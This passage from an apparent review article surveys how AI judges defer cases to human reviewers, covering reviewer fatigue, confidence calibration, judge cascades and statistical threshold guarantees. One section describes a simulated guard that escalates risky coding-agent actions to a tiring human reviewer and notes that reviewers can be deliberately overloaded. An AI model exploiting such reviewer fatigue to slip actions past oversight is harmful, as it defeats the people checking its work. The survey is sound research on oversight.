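accuracy of the whole system = accuracy of the evaluator + α × E,

where α is the share of comments that moderators review and E, the review efficiency, is the share of those reviewed comments that the evaluator had got wrong. Since E cannot exceed 1, reviewing 1% of comments can add at most one percentage point. One of their models was right on 96.3% of comments from news sites, so a team with that capacity could correct at most 27% of its errors.

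Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways to choose which comments moderators review when they can review only 0.1% to 20% of them. The first selects the comments with the highest predicted probability of being toxic, p. The second selects the most uncertain comments, those with the highest p × (1 − p), which peaks at a probability of 50%. If moderators never err and all errors are equally bad, the second method also prioritizes the comments where review is expected to prevent the most errors. It consistently helped the combined system of model and moderators separate toxic comments from harmless ones better than the first method did. On Wikipedia comments, switching to it helped more than any change of model.

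The comparison was less one-sided when moderators could review many comments. The models wrongly flagged more comments than they wrongly passed, so with enough capacity, reviewing the most likely violations first eventually found more errors per review than reviewing the most uncertain comments first. The uncertainty order still gave better results for the system as a whole. This is evidence against Meta's practice of reviewing the most likely violations first, but it isn't decisive, because Meta also weighs severity and spread, which Kivlichan and colleagues' measures leave out, and their simulated moderators label every comment correctly.

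### Dividing cases among reviewers

When reviewers can err, it matters which of them gets a case. One reviewer may be the best choice for every individual case but cannot take them all. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF for this problem. It divides the cases into batches, such as one day's work, and takes as input a capacity matrix, which lists how many cases each reviewer can handle in each batch. A zero can represent a day off.

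DeCCaF first estimates how likely the evaluator and each reviewer are to be right on each case. It uses one model for the whole team, which needs only one reviewer's verdict per past case, roughly the data an ordinary business has. A solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch that maximizes the expected number of correct verdicts, weighted by the cost of errors, without exceeding anyone's capacity.

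Planning the whole batch can produce quite different assignments from handling cases one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that handles case 1 first gives it to Ana and leaves case 2 to Ben, with 0.45 expected errors. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana reduces that to 0.20.

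Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts that an alert model had flagged as possible fraud. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the decisions roughly equally. In one scenario, accepting a fraud cost 1 and rejecting an honest applicant cost 0.057. The cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival deferral method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF was significantly better than the rival in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, the comparison with the rival was inconclusive, and DeCCaF was no better than random assignment. This was at least partly because the model of the analysts' skill was worse than chance at distinguishing their correct decisions from their incorrect ones.

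*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by an overlapping team, shows how fragile such estimates can be. It is a public fraud dataset with verdicts from 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios, which vary the batch size, the share of cases that people can review, the spread of capacity between analysts and the share of analysts who are absent. The loss is the number of missed frauds plus a much smaller penalty for each honest applicant turned away. When a model decided every case, the loss was 918. When the system drew on the full range of analysts, assigning cases to them at random within their capacity limits gave an average loss of 746 to 768, depending on the settings. Modelling each analyst and finding the best assignment by linear programming gave 765 to 789, and was worse than random assignment in every one of those settings.

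The researchers suggest that the history contained too few frauds for the model to learn which analysts tend to miss them. Linear programming did beat random assignment when all the analysts were of one simpler kind, such as those who mostly follow the machine's score. Real reviewers may be easier or harder to predict than the simulated ones. Feedzai (2025), the fraud-prevention company behind both projects, has since released OpenL2D, a tool for generating synthetic experts to specification, which will make such tests easier to run but no more realistic.

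A company without a long history of verdicts has to learn its reviewers' skills while it is already assigning cases to them. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study this problem for teams of people and machines, each with a fixed share of the work. They prove that the best rule gives each case to the member with the highest value of

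probability of being right − price,

where each member's price stays the same for all cases. The price represents the value of that member's time, and the price of a reviewer in great demand is high. With one person and one machine, the rule gives the person the cases on which their advantage is largest, until their share runs out.

The right penalties are unknown at the start, so the system adjusts them as it goes. It keeps a running count for each member, which rises when the member receives a case and falls when a case goes to someone else. The member's score is their estimated accuracy minus half the count. For a reviewer whose share is 10%, receiving a case raises the count by 0.9 and lowers the score by 0.45. Each case that goes to someone else then restores 0.05, until the penalty is gone. Because every member has a share to fill, the system also keeps getting new evidence about all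 of them, without the occasional test deferrals that Mou and colleagues suggest.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of data, including noisy photographs shared between one human annotator and an image classifier. It consistently made fewer errors than random assignment in the same proportions. Having to learn during the task adds errors, though. On medical images shared equally between two classifiers, about 23% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that knew each classifier's record in advance and had no capacity limits.

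They also found that intermediate batch sizes worked best. Small batches made it hard to keep to the shares precisely, and large ones delayed learning. The method assumes that the right answer arrives soon after each verdict, which is rarely true in content moderation. It also cannot directly represent a reviewer whose accuracy falls during the day.

### Reviewers who tire

In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers with too much work are late but always right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the opposite simplification. In their system, FALCON, the reviewer answers every case immediately, but with an accuracy that depends on the number of cases n already reviewed in the session. Accuracy first rises during a warm-up:

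w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)², for n up to n_peak.

It then falls along an S-shaped curve:

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid))), for larger n.

Here w_start, w_peak and w_base are the initial, highest and lowest accuracy, n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_mid marks the middle of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In a 200-case session with the values from one of the paper's examples, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, reaches about 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

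When reviewers tire, each deferral can make them less accurate on later cases. Suppose that deferring a case raises the chance of a right verdict by 5 percentage points but makes the reviewer half a point less accurate on each of the next 20 deferred cases. The later loss totals 10 points, so the evaluator should decide the case itself, although a rule that compares it with the reviewer one case at a time would defer.

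FALCON handles this by basing each decision on a state made up of the current case and the reviewer's workload, n. The workload rises by one when the system defers and stays the same when the evaluator decides. FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, earning one point for each correct verdict. Each session has a reviewer with different, randomly drawn fatigue values, so the system learns a policy that works for a range of people.

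FALCON also has a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that go to the reviewer. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, the researchers set the bounds at 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty for deferring grows whenever the share exceeds the upper bound, and a second penalty grows whenever it falls below the lower one. The lower bound keeps people involved even when the evaluator would be more accurate without them.

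Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four sets of images. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage (the evaluator's share of the cases), multiplied by 100. This is roughly the average accuracy as coverage goes from none of the cases to all of them.

| Images | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: photographs in 100 categories | 74.0 | 71.0 |
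| Chaoyang: slides of colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K: photographs labelled by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone: microscope images of collagen fibres | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON was ahead on all four, but by only 0.9 to 1.5 points on three of them. Its lead was larger when reviewers tired faster. On CIFAR-100, with each method trained for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON beat the next-best method by 0.8 points when reviewers stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When reviewers hardly tired, dividing the cases between human and model was no more accurate than leaving them all to one or the other. The other methods had no information about fatigue, so it isn't surprising that they did worse in tests where fatigue was the main thing that varied.

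The simulated reviewers are also simpler than real ones. Every case tires them equally, and their chance of error depends only on workload, so at any point in a session they are as likely to misjudge an easy photograph as a hard one. They recover overnight but not during a session, so the model cannot represent the effect of breaks. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced their own curves with figures from a study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again came first, but the reviewers were still simulated, and they were classifying colon tissue rather than mammograms.

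### When escalating everything is worse

If each review makes the next one less reliable, escalating every case can let more harm through than escalating only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for AI agents that write and run code. Before an agent takes an action, such as deleting files or deploying software, an automated guard scores the action's risk from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. Turan collected 125 actions, deliberately including many hard ones, and labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 unacceptable. The last two groups count as dangerous.

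The simulated reviewer has a capacity of C reviews and makes no mistakes until reaching it. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th review and approves 80% of dangerous actions from then on. Turan varied the guard's threshold, which changed the escalation rate, and counted the dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

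| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer's workload explains the middle row. Escalating everything produces 125 reviews, and this reviewer would miss about 52% of the dangerous actions if they were spread evenly through those reviews. Escalating 64% produces 80 reviews, and the reviewer would miss about 36% of the dangerous actions among them. The guard lets some dangerous actions through at that rate, but the less tired reviewer catches a larger number that would otherwise be missed. Anyone who can easily create cases can also overload a reviewer deliberately.

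Even the best policy in the middle row lets through 42% of the dangerous actions, so the table is not a recommendation to escalate 64% of actions. Turan presents the shape of the result as the finding and says it follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The result also depends heavily on how far the reviewer's reliability is assumed to fall. On the same even-spread arithmetic, cutting escalation from 100% to 64% helps as long as the guard wrongly allows fewer than about 25% of the dangerous actions. If the tired reviewer's reliability never fell below 80%, the guard would have to allow fewer than about 3%. A guard that misses 10% should therefore escalate fewer cases to the reviewer in the original model, but every case to one whose reliability stays at 80% or above.

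The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model label the same actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Many of the actions may therefore be contested, and a sensible person might have approved a "dangerous" action that passes. Turan chose the fatigue curve without using the personas or fitting it to any measurements of people.

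## Benchmark tests of whether AI judges recognise their hard cases

Deferring an AI judge's low-confidence verdicts to humans works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Researchers can check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of items whose correct verdicts are known. They record the judge's verdict and confidence on each item and see whether the errors cluster at low confidence. The result depends partly on how they get the confidence number, since most AI judges don't give one by default and researchers have to ask the judge for it or calculate it.

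### Four sources of a confidence number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. When a judge is about to write "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens can serve as its confidence. Getting these label probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but users can see them only if the company that runs the model releases them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned them and Google's Gemini models stopped doing so at version 3.1 Pro, so of the three families only OpenAI's GPT models still do.

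A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Older studies found that these numbers were usually too high and clustered on a few round values. Hsiao warned the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. On fact-checking tasks, prompts of this kind cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9% to 3.8%. The longer prompt reduced accuracy in older models but not in newer ones. With recent GPT models, stated confidence also degraded less than token probabilities as the grading criteria became more subjective.

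Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure confidence as the share of samples that give the most common verdict. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time still gets full confidence. Swapping the order of two answers is a cheaper consistency check. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions. When a single model had written all six answers, so that they were close in quality, even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. People were inconsistent on about a third. The check doesn't require knowing the right answers, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass it.

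Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges, so these ten are worth about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5.

The remaining source is the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a formula that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right.

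### Probes improve calibration more than discrimination

Radharapu and colleagues trained such probes for eight judges built on Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, including three trained specifically for judging. Each probe used activations from the end of the judge's output, and training minimised the Brier score, the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The training data came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Some pairs test correctness, and others record which answer people preferred.

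The researchers compared the probes with stated confidence and with agreement across ten samples. These are the expected calibration errors for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, where lower is better.

| Test items | Stated number | Agreement across ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench (not used in training) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
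| RewardBench (not used in training) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. The probe had the lowest error on it for seven of the eight judges. On RewardBench, which is easier, the judges' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe for all eight. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right so often on RewardBench that confidence that would usually be too high is about right, while the probe's estimates are too low.

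A probe that mainly lowers confidence on all items will improve calibration on hard ones without helping to identify which to defer. That seems to be mostly what happened on JudgeBench. For the large Llama judge, the probe roughly halved the calibration error, but its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for the judge's stated confidence. Across the seven judges in that comparison, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. At 0.52, deferring the least confident verdicts would be barely better than deferring at random. The probe was the best of eleven signals for five of the judges, often by a very small margin. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

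### How often JEV is confidently wrong

Li and colleagues tested the commercial judge JEV much more directly as a first stage for deferral. They gathered 5,172 judgments: 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench, 3,000 checks from the HaluEval benchmark of whether an answer agreed with supplied evidence, 150 checks of final answers, and 172 easy controls. They compared JEV with fourteen language models and two reward models, which are trained to score answers. JEV returns label probabilities directly, whereas the language models had to state theirs, so the study compares two kinds of confidence as well as different judges.

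The table shows how JEV and GPT-6 Astra did on the preference pairs when each judged a pair once.

| | RewardBench: JEV | RewardBench: GPT-6 | JudgeBench: JEV | JudgeBench: GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.745 | 0.907 |
| Share of errors with confidence of at least 0.9 | 21% | 41% | 12% | 25% |
| Error rate among verdicts with that confidence | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% |

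In the third row, 12% to 21% of JEV's errors were confident ones, against 25% to 41% of GPT-6's and more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. However, a judge can get a low figure here simply by being confident less often. On JudgeBench, JEV gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to only 138 of 350 pairs. A threshold at that level would have sent the other 212 to review and caught 66 of JEV's 75 errors, leaving nine among the 138 verdicts kept. GPT-6 gave that confidence to roughly 300 pairs, so the same threshold would have sent about 50 to review and caught 18 of its 24 errors, leaving six among the roughly 300 kept. GPT-6 also had the higher AUROC on both benchmarks. JEV's advantage is that it gives a usable signal at a tiny fraction of the price.

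JEV's verdicts were also fairly stable when it was confident. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its original confidence was 0.9 or more on only three of those. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, original confidence was 0.9 or more in about half of the reversals.

JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to its errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Li and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how elaborately an answer is written while keeping its content fixed. When the two answers had the same style, JEV was right 85.4% of the time, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.84. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV's accuracy fell to 76.6% and its AUROC to 0.76, while GPT-6's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Among pairs on which JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% when the wrong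 answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. A threshold of 0.99 would have removed most of JEV's confident errors on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, but it would also have escalated 76% of those pairs.

The judges' confidence no longer helped identify wrong verdicts when they assessed longer text with nothing to check it against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged whether 200 general chatbot responses contained made-up claims. They agreed with the human labels 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so raising the confidence threshold would have sent more responses to review without picking out the wrong verdicts. Agreement rose to about 69% when the judges could compare a summary with its source document, though the summaries and their labels also differed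 from the chatbot responses and theirs in other ways.

Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the benchmark's labels. In a sample of 240 HaluEval answers, JEV disagreed with the supplied labels on 30 and GPT-6 on 32. After people on the research team corrected the labels, ten of JEV's errors and four of GPT-6's remained. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that calibrating a judge against fallible human labels measures agreement with the annotators, which can differ from correctness. If a judge and an annotator are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree only 82% of the time, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. The judge can look more accurate than it is if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but the correction also assumes that the judge and the annotators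 err independently.

### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues then tested the whole procedure, which they call a cascade. They chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 pairs and applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. JEV kept 68.5% of these and escalated the rest to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had got wrong. The cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It did better because JEV was confident and correct on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

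Most of those pairs came from RewardBench, where the cascade scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-6 while escalating a quarter of cases. On JudgeBench it escalated 65% of cases and scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-6, a difference small enough to be chance. The same method of choosing a threshold failed with a different second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced a threshold of 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench, so easier cases largely determined the threshold used for the harder ones.

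For a live test, the researchers fixed their plan in advance and took two sets of pairs on which JEV was weak, one from PPE and one from a part of JudgeBench with answers by a different model. They labelled 100 pairs from each set and chose the most permissive threshold that kept a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss relative to GPT-6 within two points. The resulting thresholds were strict, at 0.95 and 0.99. On the other 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the cascade and GPT-6 were each right 90.2% of the time. The cascade escalated 74% of pairs and saved about a quarter of GPT-6's cost. Cautious thresholds protected accuracy, but savings are small when the first judge is weak because it can decide few pairs without escalation.

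Escalation to another model can't fix errors that both models make. This mattered little on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 cases JEV got wrong. Shared errors mattered much more when grading work against a rubric, a list of criteria such as the fluency of an essay. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV with three low-cost language models on 5,003 rubric judgments. When JEV was wrong with its highest confidence, 96% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with thresholds chosen using the right answers, no cascade starting with JEV beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Using more expensive models as the second stage did not help much either.

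A stronger model can work out the answers to puzzles and programs, but rubric scores depend partly on convention. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, JEV and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters, which may mean only that the models used a stricter scale. A human panel could correct this shared difference, while another model might not. But neither study sent escalated cases to people, so the results show how well JEV's confidence picks cases for a stronger AI judge, but not how well people would judge those cases.

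### Why a judge can look better than people on disputed items

Calculating the AUROC figures above requires a single right verdict for each item. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people disagree about that verdict. They reanalysed three software benchmarks: 1,163 summaries of computer code with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability. The usual practice is to take the median rating and count the judge as accurate if it matches. The researchers instead grouped items by how much the raters agreed and compared the judge with people within each group. Their measure of agreement is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

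If three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5 and an AI judge gives it 3, pooling the human ratings favours the judge, because its score matches their average even though they disagreed.

- The judge's distance from the median is 0, so it looks perfect. A judge that gave 3 to everything without reading it would look just as good here.
- The average distance between two of the people is 2.67, so they look far worse. But each person is being compared with other individuals, whose quirks the median smooths out.
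- A fairer test compares each person with the median of the other two. The distances are 3, 0 and 3, an average of 2.
- Part of the remaining gap comes from how the item got into the disputed group in the first place. It is there because these three people disagreed, which guarantees that some of them look bad. The judge's rating played no part in the selection.

The real data show both effects. Raters scored how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant, and it shrank to 0.03 when one group of raters determined which messages were disputed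 and another supplied the ratings for the comparison.

Even against a fairer human baseline, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 for both Java and Python on the code summaries that divided people most about how well they covered the code. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries counted as disputed. The person also appeared to beat the human baseline, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do, because an ordinary rater can get a lead in the same way.

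Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, although the gap on readability could have been chance. Newer models did not consistently close these gaps. On commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with people more than GPT-4 had about how well a message described a change (0.54 against 0.41), but less about how well it explained the reason for the change (0.60 against 0.75). The human baselines were 0.65 and 0.78. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, and no newer judge beat the original one in more than four of nine comparisons. Two systems that combine several AI ratings scored at least as high as the human baseline on readability. One of them, CodeVisionary, also roughly matched it on how concise the code summaries were, but otherwise both fell short.

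The newer models were also well behind on summaries that all three people had rated identically, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that a model can get better at understanding code without learning how a particular group of people uses a five-point scale. The comparison also somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies had picked them as the best performers on the same data, and He and colleagues reused those studies' prompts.

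He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. A deployed judge would first have to identify those items, and the study doesn't show whether any of these judges could, because it measured agreement rather than confidence. The researchers identified contested items from three to nine human ratings per item, which a company doesn't have when it is deciding whether to ask a person.

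### Moving to a new kind of case

A benchmark AUROC averages over the benchmark's labelled items, so it can hide poor performance on some kinds of item and is weak evidence about cases unlike them. A common response is to recalibrate, which means fitting a formula that converts a judge's confidence into a more accurate probability. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a formula fitted in one domain still works in another. They ran 1,176 transfers across thirteen judges and eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and code.

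The simplest formula, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the confidence by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling also shifts all the log-odds up or down by a fitted amount. For the main group of eight small open models, the Brier score changed as follows, where a negative change is an improvement.

| Formula | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
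|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | From another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen local labels were therefore more useful than a formula borrowed from elsewhere. But the raw scores were very poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414, when answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The best method in the table lowered the average to about 0.243, so much of the gain may have come from pulling extreme numbers towards the middle. Stronger judges had less to gain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began at 0.232, a borrowed Platt formula made the score worse by 0.052 on average. Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on 32 to 64 labels from each benchmark improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but worsened them on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

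Temperature scaling can improve calibration, but it keeps the confidence scores in the same order, so a company that defers the lowest-scoring 20% of cases defers the same cases as before. Recalibration can do harm if the deferral threshold stays fixed. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling pushed many scores below a threshold of 0.5, which cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of decisions.

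Some labels from the new domain are necessary unless one can assume something about how it relates to the old one. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case in which a judge gives every item in the new domain the same score. In one possible world 25% of the answers are correct, and in another 75% are. The unlabelled items look identical in both worlds, so any formula must give the same probability of correctness in both, and that probability is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

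JEV's live test avoided this problem because the researchers had labelled 100 pairs from each new set. But the PPE set mixed five sources. On the one that tests whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions, the AUROC of JEV's confidence was only 0.57, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the others. A sample of 100 pairs from five sources is too small to reveal such a weakness reliably, and a single threshold for the whole set does not correct it.

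## Statistical guarantees for the cases a judge keeps

The researchers who tested JEV chose thresholds on about a hundred labelled pairs and then measured how well those thresholds worked. A company about to rely on an AI judge would like some assurance beforehand. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a way to provide it, called selective evaluation. A statistical test on labelled cases sets the confidence threshold below which the judge gives no verdict.

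The user picks two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the verdicts the judge keeps. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that the method picks a threshold that misses this target. The method then looks for a threshold λ such that

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### From labelled cases to a threshold

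People first label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face. If several people label the same case, the majority's choice counts. The judge then gives a verdict and its confidence on each case. For any candidate threshold, one can count the n cases the judge would keep and the k of those on which it disagrees with people.

The observed rate, k / n, may be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound instead:

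R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 kept cases and δ is 0.1. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, and the upper bound is about 7.6%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in ten would contain 10 or fewer disagreements. This threshold therefore meets a 10% target but not a 5% one.

The test starts with the strictest threshold and moves down until the bound exceeds the target. Here is an invented example with 500 labelled pairs.

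| Threshold | Pairs kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 17 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.80 | 320 | 26 | 8.1% | 10.4% |

With a 10% target, the test fails at a threshold of 0.80, so the judge uses 0.85 and keeps 52% of pairs. Someone who looked only at the observed rates would also have accepted 0.80. With a 5% target, even the strictest threshold fails, so the judge keeps no pairs.

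Testing thresholds in sequence and stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of choosing a bad one to at most δ, because a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. Testing many thresholds and choosing any that passed would make it more likely that the chosen one was bad and had passed by luck.

Jung and colleagues also apply the test to a cascade of judges, from cheap to expensive. They calibrate each judge on the cases earlier ones left undecided, and divide δ equally among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

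### Simulated Annotators

The test can use many kinds of confidence score, but with a poor one the judge keeps few cases. In Jung and colleagues' own method, Simulated Annotators, the judge is given five examples of one person's past choices and predicts that person's choice on the new case. It does this for five people, and the predicted probabilities are averaged. The answer with the highest average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence score.

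For GPT-4 Turbo on a set of general chatbot answers, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 with ordinary label probabilities to 0.095, and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of this gain seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people, because the calibration error still fell to 0.113 and the AUROC rose to 0.705 when the researchers gave the examples random labels. Real labels mattered more on summaries of online posts, where they raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels raised it only to 0.734.

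### Results, and the other 44%

On those summaries, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement, with δ at 0.1. They calibrated on 500 labelled cases and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all weak by current standards.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
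| GPT-4, with its stated probability of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, with thresholds based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The success rate of 90.8% is close to the 90% that δ implies. The last two rows have similar coverage, although they also differ in the number of judges. A company normally calibrates once, so with this method it has roughly a one in ten chance of missing its target, and it won't be able to tell from the calibration set if it has missed.

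The guarantee doesn't apply to the 44% of cases that the judges left undecided, and nobody in the experiment decided them afterwards. At that rate, a million pairs would need about 443,000 human reviews, more than most teams could do. A developer could drop those cases instead, but would then compare models only on the pairs that are easier to judge.

Some of the undecided cases are contested. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of people backed the majority's choice on pairs that the judges kept, compared with 81.5% on pairs they left undecided. The difference is real but modest. People who voted at random would average about 69% to 75% on this measure, because one side usually gets more votes by chance. People therefore broadly agree on many of the undecided pairs, and a panel could give a fairly stable answer on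 those. The judges also kept some contested cases, such as a pair of summaries on which only 60% of people backed the majority.

### More coverage for a weaker promise

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep more cases by relaxing the guarantee. Like the JEV researchers, they average the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair. They then choose the loosest threshold at which

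(disagreements + 1) / cases kept ≤ α.

With 200 kept cases and a 10% target, SCOPE's rule allows 19 disagreements, while Jung and colleagues' test allows 14. SCOPE allows more because its 10% is an average over many possible calibration sets, so any single calibration may well exceed it. For one judge trained specifically for comparisons, the disagreement rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that a large share of calibrations ended above 10%.

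On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, SCOPE kept 25% to 54% of cases, depending on the judge, while a version of Jung and colleagues' method kept 17% to 23%. But that version measured confidence by the votes of five simulated annotators. Those votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and in practice the version could accept only unanimous cases. The original method averages probabilities, which gives a much finer scale, so the comparison probably exaggerates SCOPE's advantage.

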